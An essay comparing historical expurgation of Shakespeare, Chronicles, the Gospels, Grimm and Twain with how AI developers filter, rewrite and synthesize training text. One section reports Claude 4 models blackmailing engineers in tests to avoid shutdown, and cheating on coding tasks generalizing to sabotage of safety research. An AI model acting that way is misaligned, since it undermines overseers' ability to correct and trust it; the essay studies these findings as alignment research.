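# Editing Texts for Moral Instruction: What It Achieved, and What It Suggests for AI Training Data

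## What expurgation is, and why AI developers now edit texts too

Expurgation means removing or changing parts of a text because an editor judges them immoral or offensive. It is also called bowdlerizing, after Thomas Bowdler (1754–1825), who with his sister Henrietta prepared an edition of Shakespeare for English families. Developers of AI language models now similarly edit the text their models learn from. They leave out or reword documents, or add new stories in which a machine behaves well.

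Harrison and Stray, in *Expurgating the Classics*, a collection of essays on Greek and Latin authors, distinguish expurgation from censorship. An expurgator wants people to read a book, minus some of its contents, whereas a censor can forbid it outright. The two editors define expurgation as "the deliberate removal (purging) of offensive matter from texts", as quoted in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s 2013 review of the book. That definition is a little narrow, because their contributors also describe changes other than removal. Gail Trimble, writing on the Roman poet Catullus, found that translators and commentators left an obscene word in Latin, wrote "love" or "kiss" for a sexual act, and turned the young man addressed in one poem into a girl. She also argues that many of these editors were protecting the poet's reputation as much as the reader, since they wanted to give prominence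 to the poems they thought were his best.

### Homes, schools and religious authorities

Expurgation has had three main settings. One was the home, where a parent reading aloud skipped unsuitable passages. Yarn's *The sanitized Shakespeare of Mary Lamb and Henrietta Bowdler* traces the Bowdlers' *Family Shakespeare*, first published in 1807, to this habit. The introduction to the *Family Shakespeare* presents the edition as an imitation of their father, who read the plays to the family and skipped anything that might make them blush. The later edition promised to omit expressions that "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family", according to the First Amendment encyclopedia of Middle Tennessee State University. Charles and Mary Lamb, whose prose *Tales from Shakespeare* appeared in the same year as the Bowdlers' first edition, imagined a brother in the father's role, choosing passages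 of the real plays fit for his sister to hear.

Schoolteachers could not simply drop the authors concerned. Harrison attributes much of the history of Horace's expurgation to the poet's central place in the Latin syllabus. T. J. Leary, another contributor to *Expurgating the Classics*, concludes that no publisher could have brought out the 1884 school edition of Martial, a Roman writer of often obscene epigrams, without some censorship. Some teachers made edits during lessons. Yarn tells of a professor at Queen's College, London, in the 1890s who stopped a class in the sleepwalking scene of *Macbeth*. He had the students find a word on the next page by counting, cross it out and write "thou" instead, so that Lady Macbeth's line read "Out thou spot".

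Religious authorities expurgated books to enforce discipline, and often gave the owners no say. In the 1260s, on the orders of Pope Clement IV, Jewish communities in Aragon had to hand over their books so that Dominican friars could censor them. Religious and moral grounds also overlapped in private editing. Late in life, Thomas Bowdler removed the passages he thought irreligious from Edward Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*.

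The best-known cases span more than two thousand years. In Plato's *Republic* (about 375 BC), Socrates proposes striking out lines of Homer that would teach the city's future guardians to fear death. In France, the duke of Montausier and the scholar Pierre-Daniel Huet oversaw an edition of the Latin classics for the Dauphin, the heir of Louis XIV. It ran to sixty-four volumes, most of them published between 1673 and 1691. Its label, *ad usum Delphini* ("for the use of the Dauphin"), became a general term for expurgated works (Munari, *La Collezione ad usum Delphini di Huet e Montausier (1674-1730)*). The Bowdlers' Shakespeare came out in 1807 with twenty plays and in 1818 with thirty-six. In 2023 Puffin Books published new versions of Roald Dahl's children's books that left out language it considered inappropriate.

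### Four operations and three tests

An editor who wants a story to teach better morals can cut it, change it, comment on it or write a new one in its place. Cutting removes a passage and closes the gap. Changing replaces a word, speech or event with a different one. Both produce a patched story, which is altered in some places and otherwise left as it was. Commenting leaves the text alone and adds a gloss, a note on how the reader should judge it. David Butterfield describes commentators who kept the offending lines of Lucretius, the Roman poet who denied an afterlife, so that they could argue against them. A new story usually centers on an exemplar, a character for the reader to imitate.

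All four have counterparts in preparing AI training text. Filtering corresponds to cutting. A classifier, which is a program that sorts documents, marks the unwanted ones, and the developer leaves them out. In rewriting, a language model turns an unwanted document into an acceptable version. Labelling adds a marker or note to a document without changing its words. Synthetic documents are new texts that a language model writes as training material. The match is not exact, because the Bowdlers cut lines, while a filter usually drops whole documents and leaves the rest as they were written.

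Three tests apply to any of these operations. The first is coherence, or whether the story still makes sense. If an editor deletes an insult but keeps the revenge, the avenger acts without a reason. Rosa Baughan, who prepared a Shakespeare for girls in the 1860s, first planned a book of excerpts but gave it up because excerpts would lose "the fitness of the sentiment in the mouth of the speaker". The second test is persuasion, or whether the story still moves anyone towards its moral. If an editor removes every temptation from a hero's path, the hero is still coherent but may give a reader very little to imitate.

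The remaining test is whether a reader can notice the edit. A seam is a place where an edit shows, through a contradiction, a gap or a change of style. Editors sometimes announced their edits instead of hiding them, which caused other problems. When the Lambs told girls in their preface that parts of Shakespeare were improper for them at their age, a reviewer complained that this was a "stimulus to juvenile curiosity". A gloss works only if the reader sees it, so the test for commenting is whether readers accept the note.

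### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text as input and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Training consists of one exercise, repeated on an enormous scale. The program receives the beginning of a document and assigns its probabilities. The training procedure compares these with the token that really comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum

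L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token and the sum runs over all positions t. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Surprising tokens thus weigh the most. Nothing in the formula refers to good or bad conduct. A murderer's speech and a saint's are both sequences to predict.

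Pretraining is the first and largest stage, when the model does this exercise on a huge general collection of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained research models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. Their filter for discussion of AI and for sinister non-human minds flagged 9.3% of that text.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of texts or conversations. Developers commonly use conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. They follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. Developers call these later stages post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which a model gets most of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and acquires the assistant's identity and values only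 afterwards. Fine-tuning can also use ordinary-looking documents instead of conversations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider documents better for teaching a model new knowledge and conversations better for teaching it how to use that knowledge, because a model has already learned most of what it knows from documents.

### Why stories about AI might affect an AI

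In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sets out a theory that links text prediction to an assistant's character. Much text consists of people talking and acting, so a model must be able to simulate those people, real or fictional, to predict it well. Anthropic calls these simulated characters personas. A chat assistant is also a persona. The user's request becomes part of a document in which a character called the Assistant replies, and the model continues the document. On this theory, later training refines the Assistant but still draws on characters the model learned in pretraining, including the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001*.

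Suppose a document breaks off after "The engineers reached for the switch, and the computer". If most stories in the collection go on to a locked door or a dead crew, a model that predicts well will give such continuations a high probability. This does no harm in a story, but developers now connect models to email and other software, where the continuation can be a real message containing a threat. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour that a pretrained model produces when a prompt gives it a particular persona, such as an AI assistant. They use "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where text about badly behaved AI makes that mix worse.

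Anthropic took up the idea after its Claude 4 models, in tests built around fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the training for good behaviour had accidentally encouraged this, whether the habit had spread from other parts of training, or whether the safety training had not covered such situations and the model had fallen back on expectations from pretraining. They settled mainly on the third explanation, because the safety training had consisted almost wholly of ordinary chat, while the tests let the model act through software tools. The models also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the good conduct was partly attached to the trained character. That result supports the third explanation but cannot show which texts the expectations came from.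 Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction is the most likely source.

Experiments have since tested the remedy of training models on documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues found that such documents made their models choose misaligned actions less often. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports effects that mostly faded after further training and in more realistic tests, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence on durability mixed. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants also picked up habits from human characters in short stories.

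### Where the comparison with a child may fail

Some writers compare shaping an AI to raising a child. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, calls the supply of frightening AI stories "a failure in parenting" and wants models to have something like the moral lessons of children's literature. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, see some analogy between shaping Claude and raising a child, but they add that Anthropic has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that it also has a commercial incentive.

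A child in the Bowdlers' drawing room heard one version of *Othello* and might not come across another for years. A model's training data, by contrast, usually includes the original as well, often in many copies, along with commentary on the edits. The Middle Tennessee State University entry on Thomas Bowdler, for example, prints several of Shakespeare's lines next to Bowdler's replacements. Adding an edited version to such a collection doesn't hide the original. A developer who filters the entire collection can withhold the original everywhere, which no father could do, provided that the filter also catches quotations and summaries.

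The child also knows who is speaking. Children accept a bedtime moral in large part because of the parent's authority, and they can ask why the wolf was wrong. Pretraining involves no such relationship. Even when a document names its source, the name may make little difference. *Story Imprinting* reports a 2025 finding by Slocum and colleagues that a source's objective credibility did not change how far a fine-tuned model adopted the source's beliefs.

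Models also differ from listeners in learning by prediction, which matters for the gloss. A listener can understand a cruel act and reject it, but a model must learn to predict both the act and its condemnation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* notes that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations, so notes of the form "do not do this" may work poorly. Framing can still help. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led to much wider misbehaviour, including sabotage of safety research, and that the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training instructions explicitly asked for the cheating. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

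A single story probably matters less to a model in pretraining than to a child, because it is a tiny share of what the model predicts, but patterns that recur across documents have a cumulative effect. *Social Priors* (2026) cites earlier work in which models acted on statements that appeared only in their training data and inferred facts that no single document stated. Changing how thousands of stories end might therefore affect a model a good deal, while softening one famous villain would change very little. In fine-tuning, each text makes up a larger share of the data because the set is small.

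Children and models also encounter stories at different stages. A child who hears a story already has a personality and a family, and can ask whether the hero is like them. A model usually goes through nearly all its stories before developers give it an assistant's identity. Once it has that identity, though, resemblance seems to influence it much as we would expect it to influence a person. In *Story Imprinting*, the assistant adopted the habits of helpful characters more readily than those of dismissive ones.

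## Cutting passages out

An editor can cut a passage safely when nothing later in the story depends on it. If a king rides to a siege because a messenger reached him, an editor who removes the messenger must also remove the ride or give a new reason for it. Jokes are usually safe to cut because later events seldom depend on them.

Thomas Bowdler's *Twelfth Night* is an easy case because no character ever acts on the joke he cut. In the first act, two knights, Sir Toby Belch and Sir Andrew Aguecheek, trade sexual innuendo about dancing. *A Critical and Historical Analysis of Charles and Mary Lamb's Tales* (Skinner, 2011) shows that Bowdler removed this exchange but kept the knights' plan to "set about some revels".

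The porter in *Macbeth* required more care. After Macbeth has murdered the king, the nobleman Macduff knocks at the castle gate, and a porter who has been up drinking is slow to open it. He imagines that he keeps the gate of hell and is letting in a farmer, a liar and a tailor. The knocking and the open gate are necessary to the plot because Macduff goes on to find the body, but the talk of hell is not. Bowdler kept the knocks and cut the damned visitors, and Skinner judges the story as coherent as before. Shakespeare's porter also tells the farmer to have "napkins enough about you" because he will sweat in hell, and Bowdler's porter still mentions the napkins without explaining them. Most readers will overlook an unexplained detail like this more easily than a missing event.

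### David at Rabbah

The books of Chronicles in the Hebrew Bible retell much of the history in Samuel and Kings, with a cut that anyone can check against the source. Scholars call the unknown author the Chronicler, and most date the work to the fourth century BC, according to *The Purpose of the Census Narrative in Chronicles* (Shaffo, 2022).

In 2 Samuel 11–12, King David sends his general Joab to besiege Rabbah, the Ammonite capital, and stays at home. From his roof he sees Bathsheba bathing. He sleeps with her and she becomes pregnant. He then orders Joab to put her husband Uriah, a soldier at the siege, where the fighting is worst, and Uriah dies. The prophet Nathan rebukes David, and the child dies. Joab, meanwhile, has almost taken the city. He sends David a message to come and finish the siege, or Joab will get the credit for the victory. David comes, captures Rabbah and takes a crown.

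The Chronicler covers all this in three verses. The first opens in spring, "the time when kings go to war" in USCCB's *1 Chronicles*, the United States Catholic bishops' online text. Joab leads out the army and besieges Rabbah. In Samuel, David sends him, and TIPs, a reference site for Bible translators, advises them to preserve the difference. The verse then says, "David himself remained in Jerusalem." In Samuel this sentence sets up the scene on the roof, but the Chronicler reports nothing that happens in Jerusalem. The verse ends with Joab destroying Rabbah, whereas in Samuel he leaves the king to finish the job.

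In the second verse David is suddenly at Rabbah, taking the crown from the head of the Ammonite god Milcom (or of the Ammonite king, since the Hebrew consonants allow both). Omanson and Ellington's handbook, reproduced in TIPs' *Translation commentary on 1 Chronicles 20:2*, notes that the author "does not tell the reader how David came to be present". Joab's message summoning him contained nothing indecent, but the Chronicler dropped it along with the chapters around it. In the third verse David puts the inhabitants to forced labour and returns to Jerusalem, though the Chronicler never narrated his journey to Rabbah.

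At least one modern version, the *Translation for Translators* (quoted in TIPs), fills the gap by adding that David stayed in Jerusalem for a while and later "took more troops and went to help Joab".

A far longer cut immediately afterwards leaves no such trace. Between 20:3 and 20:4 the Chronicler skipped most of 2 Samuel 13–21, in which one of David's sons rapes his half-sister and another, Absalom, rebels against his father. The commentator Mark Boda, whom Shaffo quotes, calls these disasters the aftermath of David's sin with Bathsheba. The story still makes sense because the Chronicler left out the sin as well as its consequences, whereas at Rabbah he kept David's arrival but dropped the message that caused it.

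The Chronicler's motive is harder to establish. Boda thinks he was presenting "a pristine portrait of the victorious David", and Shaffo counts the adultery among many damaging details that he deleted. Others think he expected his readers to know Samuel. Bible Study Tools' *1 Chronicles 20 Footnotes* argues that a cover-up could work only on readers who had never met the story, and that he more probably left it out because it added little to his message. He also kept Bathsheba in the royal genealogy at 3:5, where the Hebrew spells her name Bath-shua. Bible Gateway's *David defeats the Ammonites* points out that this would be odd if he wanted to hide the connection. The same commentary notes that in Samuel and Kings the affair helps explain the later struggle over the succession, while in Chronicles the crown passes smoothly to Solomon.

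The Chronicler did not remove every sin, either. In 1 Chronicles 21, David orders a forbidden census, and a plague follows. For decades, scholars' best explanation was that the Chronicler needed this story to justify the site of the Temple, because David ends the plague by building an altar there. In 1995, Gary Knoppers argued instead that the census is part of the flattering portrait, because David appears in it as the model repentant sinner. Shaffo builds on his argument.

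Neither explanation for the missing adultery is secure. The Chronicler clearly had some version of Samuel, but that doesn't prove his audience did. The clean-up reading doesn't easily explain why he kept the census. If he kept it because David's repentance reflects well on him, he could have kept the adultery for the same reason, since David confesses in 2 Samuel 12 as soon as Nathan accuses him. A simpler explanation is that the Chronicler needed the census for his account of the Temple and didn't need the adultery for anything in Chronicles. He may also have wanted to protect David.

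Chronicles leaves out David's adultery with Bathsheba and the death he arranged for her husband, Uriah, but the omission hardly matters to readers who know Samuel. *Matthew Henry's Commentary* recalls Uriah when it discusses the siege of Rabbah, and notes that Chronicles repeats the rest of the story without that part. A reader who has only Chronicles finds David staying in Jerusalem in one verse and taking the crown at Rabbah in the next, with no account of how he got there.

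### Who cut the Family Shakespeare, and how much

Henrietta Bowdler edited the anonymous *Family Shakespeare* of 1807. Her brother Thomas edited the enlarged version of 1818, which carried his name, and for a long time he got the credit for both. Burden (2006), in *Pre-Victorian Prudery*, sets out the evidence for Henrietta's editorship, which the historian Noel Perrin assembled in 1969. It consists mainly of letters from people who knew the family, including a note in which her nephew calls the Shakespeare "my Aunt's edition". Yarn adds that many of Henrietta's edits survive in her brother's text.

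Henrietta removed what she thought indecent or irreligious, and scenes that bored her. Thomas restored the scenes she had found boring, but he was stricter about indecency. Whiki's *Perrin 1969*, a set of reading notes on Perrin's history, records that Thomas cut hundreds of passages she had kept.

Estimates of how much the Bowdlers cut are uncertain. EBSCO's *Bowdler Publishes The Family Shakespeare*, an encyclopedia article, says that Thomas removed more than 10 percent of Shakespeare's text. Smithsonian magazine's *The Bowdlers Wanted to Clean Up Shakespeare*, relying on Oxford Dictionaries, gives about 10 percent for Henrietta's edition. Neither includes a line count, and the editions differed too much for one figure to be safely applied to both. About 10 percent is believable for Henrietta, who also cut passages she found dull. The share for Thomas remains uncertain. However, Burden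 compared his text with the edition Thomas worked from and lists the cuts in an appendix of some 240 pages, from which the share could be calculated.

The percentage would be a poor guide to the damage anyway, because cutting two lines can be enough to make a scene confusing. In the first scene of *Othello*, Iago wakes the Venetian senator Brabantio at night and shouts that thieves have robbed him. In Shakespeare's text, Iago explains almost at once, with a crude image of a black ram mounting a white ewe, that Brabantio's daughter Desdemona is with Othello. Thomas cut the image. Burden complains that Iago now hurries the old man out of bed for no apparent reason. This slightly overstates the problem, since Iago does tell him later in the scene that "your daughter and the Moor are now together", but until then the reader doesn't know why Iago has woken him.

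*Romeo and Juliet* shows how such leftovers arise. Juliet's nurse tells a long, bawdy anecdote about a fall Juliet had as a small girl, and Lady Capulet orders her to hold her peace. Thomas cut the anecdote but kept the order, even though the rambling that prompted it was gone. Burden traces this to Thomas's principle of removing only what might raise a blush, since the order itself was not indecent. He judged each line by its own words, not by whether it still had anything to answer. A filter that sorts AI training text one document at a time can similarly miss how one document depends on another.

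Thomas did consider how much of the story depended on a major character. In the two parts of *Henry IV*, young Prince Hal carouses with the disreputable knight Falstaff before he reforms and becomes king. According to Skinner, Thomas believed that he could not remove Falstaff without endangering the story of Hal's reform. Instead, he trimmed the knight's oaths and sexual jokes, and cut the prostitute Doll Tearsheet along with her tavern scene. The plot survived but lost some of its force. Thomas also deleted Hal's joke about buying virgins by the hundred, and Skinner notes that a prince who starts out less vulgar has less to reform.

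A cut in *The Tempest* may even have made the moral worse. In Shakespeare's play, the magician Prospero says he treated Caliban, now his slave, kindly until Caliban tried to rape Prospero's daughter. Skinner reports that Thomas removed Caliban's wish to rape her and have children with her, but kept the descriptions of him as a "freckled whelp" without a human shape. A reader who hears less about the crime is more likely to think Caliban is enslaved because of his birth and looks.

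### Two plays that resisted

Thomas wrote special prefaces for the plays that he could not clean to his own satisfaction. In the preface to *Othello*, he concluded that Iago's arguments and false proofs of Desdemona's adultery had to stay, however indelicate they were. He argued on moral grounds that nobody would wish to "aggravate the guilt of Othello" by leaving out the circumstances that make Iago's story look true. Othello kills his wife because he believes Iago, and cutting the lewd evidence would make him more wicked, since he would then kill her on almost no grounds. Thomas also felt unable to erase all of Othello's furious abuse, because that would alter his character and end up "destroying the Tragedy".

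So he printed the play with a warning that advised families who still thought it unsuitable to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet" (quoted by EBSCO). The parlour was where a family read aloud together, and the cabinet was a small private room. The scholar Adam Kitzes, cited in Smithsonian magazine, remarked that this was ironic advice in an edition meant for reading aloud.

Thomas had even more trouble with *Measure for Measure*. Claudio is sentenced to death for making his betrothed pregnant. His sister Isabella, who is about to become a nun, pleads for him with the deputy Angelo, who offers to spare Claudio if she will sleep with him. The Duke, in disguise, arranges for Mariana, whom Angelo once jilted, to take Isabella's place in the dark. Angelo orders the execution anyway, and the jailer sends him another man's head. Nearly every step of the plot depends on a sexual act or proposal.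 Claudio would not be sentenced if his betrothed were not pregnant, and Isabella would then have no reason to visit Angelo.

Thomas wrote that the indecent expressions in *Measure for Measure* were "so interwoven with the story" that he could hardly separate the two, though he trusted that he had managed it. He had not tried in 1818, when, Burden found, he reprinted a stage version by the actor John Philip Kemble unaltered. Thomas's own version followed in 1820, and he grew so proud of it that he was happy for readers to judge the whole edition by that one play. The plot depends on a pregnancy, so he could only soften the wording. In EBSCO's example, Shakespeare's Lucio says of Claudio, "He hath got his friend with child", and Thomas printed "His friend's with child by him".

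Cutting passages could not resolve some of Bowdler's objections. In the preface reprinted with *Measure for Measure* in The Bowdler Shakespeare, he protested that Angelo "can scarcely be said to receive any punishment", and that someone even hopes Angelo will make a good husband. To punish Angelo, an editor would have to write something new.

### Was nothing added?

The words "nothing is added to the original text" appear on the title page of Thomas's edition. EBSCO and Smithsonian magazine both attribute them to the 1807 edition. Senate House Library's *The Family Shakespeare*, which describes a first edition displayed beside a later one, places them on the later volume, which names Thomas. Henrietta had been more candid in her preface, where she wrote, "I have occasionally substituted a word", meaning that she had replaced an obsolete word with a current one.

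Taken literally, the promise was false, because some of the replacement words were not Shakespeare's. EBSCO reports that "damned Glendower" became "vile Glendower" and that Falstaff's "belly" became his "body". Burden found a bolder substitution in *The Winter's Tale*, where the jealous Leontes pictures a husband whose wife "has been sluic'd in his absence". In Thomas's version, the husband "little thinks she's false". Skinner notes that Viola in *Twelfth Night*, who plans to pass as a eunuch in Shakespeare's text, becomes a page.

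Thomas kept his word in a looser sense. He wrote no new scenes and attached no morals. In *Twelfth Night*, the pranksters who lock the steward Malvolio in a dark room still go unpunished, and Thomas doesn't comment on them. His contemporary James Plumptre, by contrast, changed plots and characters when he purified plays. Perrin, in the notes on Whiki, says that Henrietta replaced almost no words: "She just cut." If so, the promise would have fit her edition better than his, though hers did not carry it.

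An editor can also change what happens in a story without adding a word. According to Smithsonian magazine, Ophelia's suicide in *Hamlet* became an accidental drowning in 1807. In Shakespeare's text, the queen reports that a branch broke under Ophelia, and the gravediggers and the priest talk of suicide in the next scene. The editor could have made the death an accident just by cutting what they say.

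### Jefferson's scissors

Thomas Bowdler's standard was to cut whatever might cause a blush, and it produced uneven results. He cut the mild oath "Faith" from one of Sir Andrew's lines but left it in the porter's lines in *Macbeth*. Burden noticed that in *As You Like It* he kept a remark about throwing honesty away on "a foul slut" but cut a tamer one about living "in bawdry".

Former US president Thomas Jefferson followed a clearer rule in *The Life and Morals of Jesus of Nazareth*, now called the Jefferson Bible, which he finished around 1820. He kept the moral teaching and the ordinary events of Jesus's life, and left out the miracles and the resurrection. He cut the verses he wanted out of printed New Testaments in Greek, Latin, French and English and pasted them in parallel columns. He made the book for his own use, but he also believed he was restoring the original teaching, because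 he thought later followers had added the supernatural parts. In 1813 he told John Adams that the genuine sayings were as easy to pick out as "diamonds in a dunghill".

Readers can often predict from such a rule where a cut will fall, even in the middle of a verse. Luke says that the child was named Jesus, and that an angel had chosen the name before his conception. Jefferson kept the naming and cut the clause about the angel.

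Jefferson cut miracles from the Gospels but kept a number of passages that depend on them. In John 9, the disciples see a man blind from birth and ask whose sin was to blame. Jesus answers that nobody's was, and that the man is blind so that the works of God may appear in him. Then he heals him. Jefferson kept the question and the answer but cut the healing and went straight on to the parable of the good shepherd, so in his version the man stays blind and the works of God never appear.

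A similar cut in Matthew 12 did less harm. A man with a withered hand prompts a dispute about whether it is lawful to heal on the sabbath. Jefferson kept the dispute and the Pharisees' decision to destroy Jesus, but removed the cure between them. The Pharisees still have a motive, since the argument has offended them, but no one heals the man's hand. Near the end of Jefferson's book, Herod, the ruler of Galilee, is delighted to meet Jesus because he hopes to see a miracle. Jefferson has left out all the earlier miracles, so a reader might wonder why Herod hopes for one.

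In the last verse, the mourners roll a stone across the door of the tomb and leave. This is a reasonable place for a book of morals to stop, but it doesn't explain why those same people went on to found a religion. The Gospel writers had explained that by the resurrection.

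## Changing words and events

Jefferson could create a contradiction only by leaving something out. An editor who changes a word or an event also adds something new to the story, and every later passage that depended on the old version has to change. Suppose the editor of a pirate story turns the captain's rum into lemonade. The toasts are easy to correct because they contain the word "rum", but other passages depend on the rum without mentioning it. The captain wakes with a headache, the crew mutinies while he sleeps it off, and years later his widow warns their son not to end up like his father.

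The risk grows quickly with the number of such passages. If n passages depend on the change, and the editor has the same chance p of missing each one, then the chance of leaving at least one contradiction is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance of catching them all. An editor who misses 5 percent of dependent passages has about a 23 percent chance of leaving a contradiction when there are five of them, and about 64 percent when there are twenty. To bring the risk for twenty passages down to 5 percent, the editor could miss no more than about one passage in 390.

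This is only an illustration, since it treats misses as independent. Real misses probably bunch together, because an editor who has forgotten a change will miss several passages in a row. For the same average p, bunching leaves more stories flawless and makes the flawed ones worse. The position of the change also matters, because there is little or no later text for a new ending to contradict. This made the story of George Washington and the cherry tree easy to alter for an experiment with children.

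### Herod the tetrarch

New Testament scholars call it editorial fatigue when an editor makes a change early in a passage but fails to keep it up, so the old version reappears. They can study it because the Gospels of Matthew, Mark and Luke tell many of the same stories, often in the same words. About 600 of Mark's 661 verses have a counterpart in Matthew and about 300 have one in Luke, according to *Griesbach Rethought* (Dufvevind, 2021). Most scholars think Mark wrote first and the other two reworked his book.

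Goodacre argued in *Fatigue in the Synoptics* (1998) that slips in the reworking show who copied whom. He took the term "fatigue" from Michael Goulder, who wrote in 1974 that an editor amends a story freely at first, until "the magnet of the text he is following" pulls him back (quoted in Akin, *Editorial Fatigue and the Synoptic Problem*).

Both men used the death of John the Baptist as an example. Mark calls Herod Antipas, the ruler who has John beheaded, a king, but Herod was a tetrarch, a lesser prince under Rome. Matthew opens the story with the correct title, but eight verses later he calls Herod "the king", as Mark does.

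The same verse contains a more serious slip. In Mark, Herod's wife Herodias wants John dead, while Herod protects him and likes to listen to him, so he is grieved when her daughter asks for John's head. In Matthew, Herod wants to kill John but still grieves at the request. An editor could have found the wrong title by searching for the word "king", but no search would have found the grief, because it depends on Herod's feelings about John and shares no word with the sentence that Matthew changed.

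The story of the leper shows the same pattern. In Mark, a leper comes to Jesus privately, and Jesus heals him and orders him to tell nobody. Matthew puts the healing straight after the Sermon on the Mount, with "many crowds" following Jesus, but keeps the order, so Jesus tells the man to keep secret a healing that the crowds have just watched.

In Goodacre's favourite case, Luke moves the feeding of the five thousand from a deserted place to a city, Bethsaida, but his disciples still ask Jesus to send the people away to find food and lodging in the villages around, "because we are here in a desert place". Some ancient copyists apparently noticed the problem, since a few manuscripts of Luke have a village or a deserted place where the others have the city.

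In nearly all of Goodacre's examples, the change comes near the beginning, where the writer uses his own favourite phrases, and the lapse comes later. Matthew introduces "many crowds" in four other places and Mark never does, whereas orders of silence are typical of Mark. Goodacre found no story in which Mark starts in his own manner and then slips back into Matthew's or Luke's. He admits the method is partly circular, because scholars decide what is typical of Matthew partly by comparing him with Mark.

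Some of the examples are weaker than others. When Goodacre summarized the argument on a blog, one reader pointed out that Matthew and Mark use different words for Herod's grief, which is odd if Matthew was copying without thinking. Another suggested that Matthew's Herod wanted John dead but regretted having to kill a prophet himself. That reading is reasonably plausible, because Matthew adds that Herod was afraid of the people, who honoured John. The crowds around the leper and the deserted place inside a city are harder to explain in this way.

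Goodacre also applied fatigue to the question of where Matthew and Luke got the some 220 verses they share that are not in Mark. Other scholars have disputed this part of his work most. Most scholars think both writers took the verses from a lost source, called Q. Goodacre thinks that Luke took them from Matthew and that Q never existed. In Matthew's parable of the talents, a master entrusts money to three servants. Luke's version begins with ten servants, but when the master returns, Luke reports on only three: "the first", "the second" and "the other". Goodacre reasoned that if both writers had used Q, Matthew should sometimes show fatigue in the shared verses too, but Goodacre found no case of it.

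Hägerland (2019) rejects this reasoning in *Editorial Fatigue and the Existence of Q*. He sees no reason to assume that Matthew would have treated Q as he treated Mark, or as Luke treated Q. He also offers an example of fatigue in Matthew, which the New Testament scholar Alan Garrow identifies as Matthew 3:7–12. In that passage, John the Baptist calls a group of Pharisees and Sadducees a brood of vipers, then tells the same people that he baptizes them. The remark fits in Luke, where John is speaking to crowds who have come to be baptized.

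Hägerland's objection applies only to the case against Q. The Herod and leper stories remain evidence that Matthew used Mark. Dufvevind, whose master's thesis Hägerland supervised, goes further and defends the minority view that Mark wrote last and combined Matthew and Luke, which would make Mark's smooth versions the later ones. The parable of the servants is a good example of fatigue whether or not Q existed, because the original number of servants was probably three in either case, and Luke lost track of his ten within a few verses.

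### Rapunzel's slip

The Brothers Grimm had much longer to get a change right, since they published *Rapunzel* in 1812 and kept revising their collection until its seventh and last edition in 1857. In the story, a fairy shuts Rapunzel in a tower, and a young king secretly visits her by climbing her hair. The plot depends on the fairy finding out, because she then cuts off Rapunzel's hair and banishes her.

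In the Grimms' 1812 edition, Rapunzel asks the fairy why "my clothes have become too tight for me" (Jack Zipes's translation, reproduced in Boat Against the Current's *Quote of the Day*, 2020). She does not know she is pregnant, but the fairy understands at once. In the second edition, Rapunzel instead asks why Frau Gothel, now a sorceress, is so much heavier to pull up "als der junge König" (than the young king), as the German text in Carleton College's *1819 Version* shows. Carleton's overview, *12. Rapunzel*, dates major edits to 1837 and 1850, but the Grimms had evidently changed this line by 1819.

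The sorceress still learns of the visitor from the new question, so the plot can continue, but Rapunzel seems more foolish. In 1812 she gives herself away because nobody has told her how children are made, which is believable in a girl who has grown up in a tower. In 1819 she mentions her secret lover to the one person who must not hear of him. By the final edition she and her lover are also planning her escape, which makes the remark even stranger.

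The pregnancy also matters later in the story. The sorceress's revenge leaves the prince blind, and he wanders until he finds Rapunzel living with twins. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of the Rapunzel Fairy Tale* (2017) points out that the twins are still there in 1857. Readers of that version get no warning of them, because the tight clothes that hinted at the pregnancy in 1812 are gone.

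The Grimms dealt with the impropriety of the twins by changing an earlier passage. In the 1819 version, the couple already love each other "wie Mann und Frau", like husband and wife. In a later version, which *Women in Translation* gives in English, the prince on his first visit asks Rapunzel to take him as her husband, and she says yes and puts her hand in his. The twins' parents are now more or less married, so the story still has a gap but no longer a contradiction.

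The Grimms made a similar change at the beginning of *Rapunzel* (parallel texts in Ashliman, 2000). In the 1812 edition, Rapunzel's mother "came to be with child", which became "came to believe that the good Lord would fulfill her wish" in the 1857 edition. She then develops a desperate craving for a salad plant in the neighbouring garden, and her husband steals it for her. Without the mention of pregnancy, readers of the 1857 edition have to guess the reason for the craving, although most adults probably do.

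### One word in *Huckleberry Finn*

In 2011 NewSouth Books published an edition of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* edited by the Twain scholar Alan Gribben. It replaces the n-word, which Twain used more than 200 times, with "slave". A change like this seems safe from fatigue, since a computer can find every instance.

The replacement causes a problem because the slur refers to a person's race, while "slave" refers to legal status. Most of the Black characters in the novel are enslaved, so the replacement usually makes sense. Jim belongs to Miss Watson when the story opens, and a reader who sees him called her slave will not notice the change.

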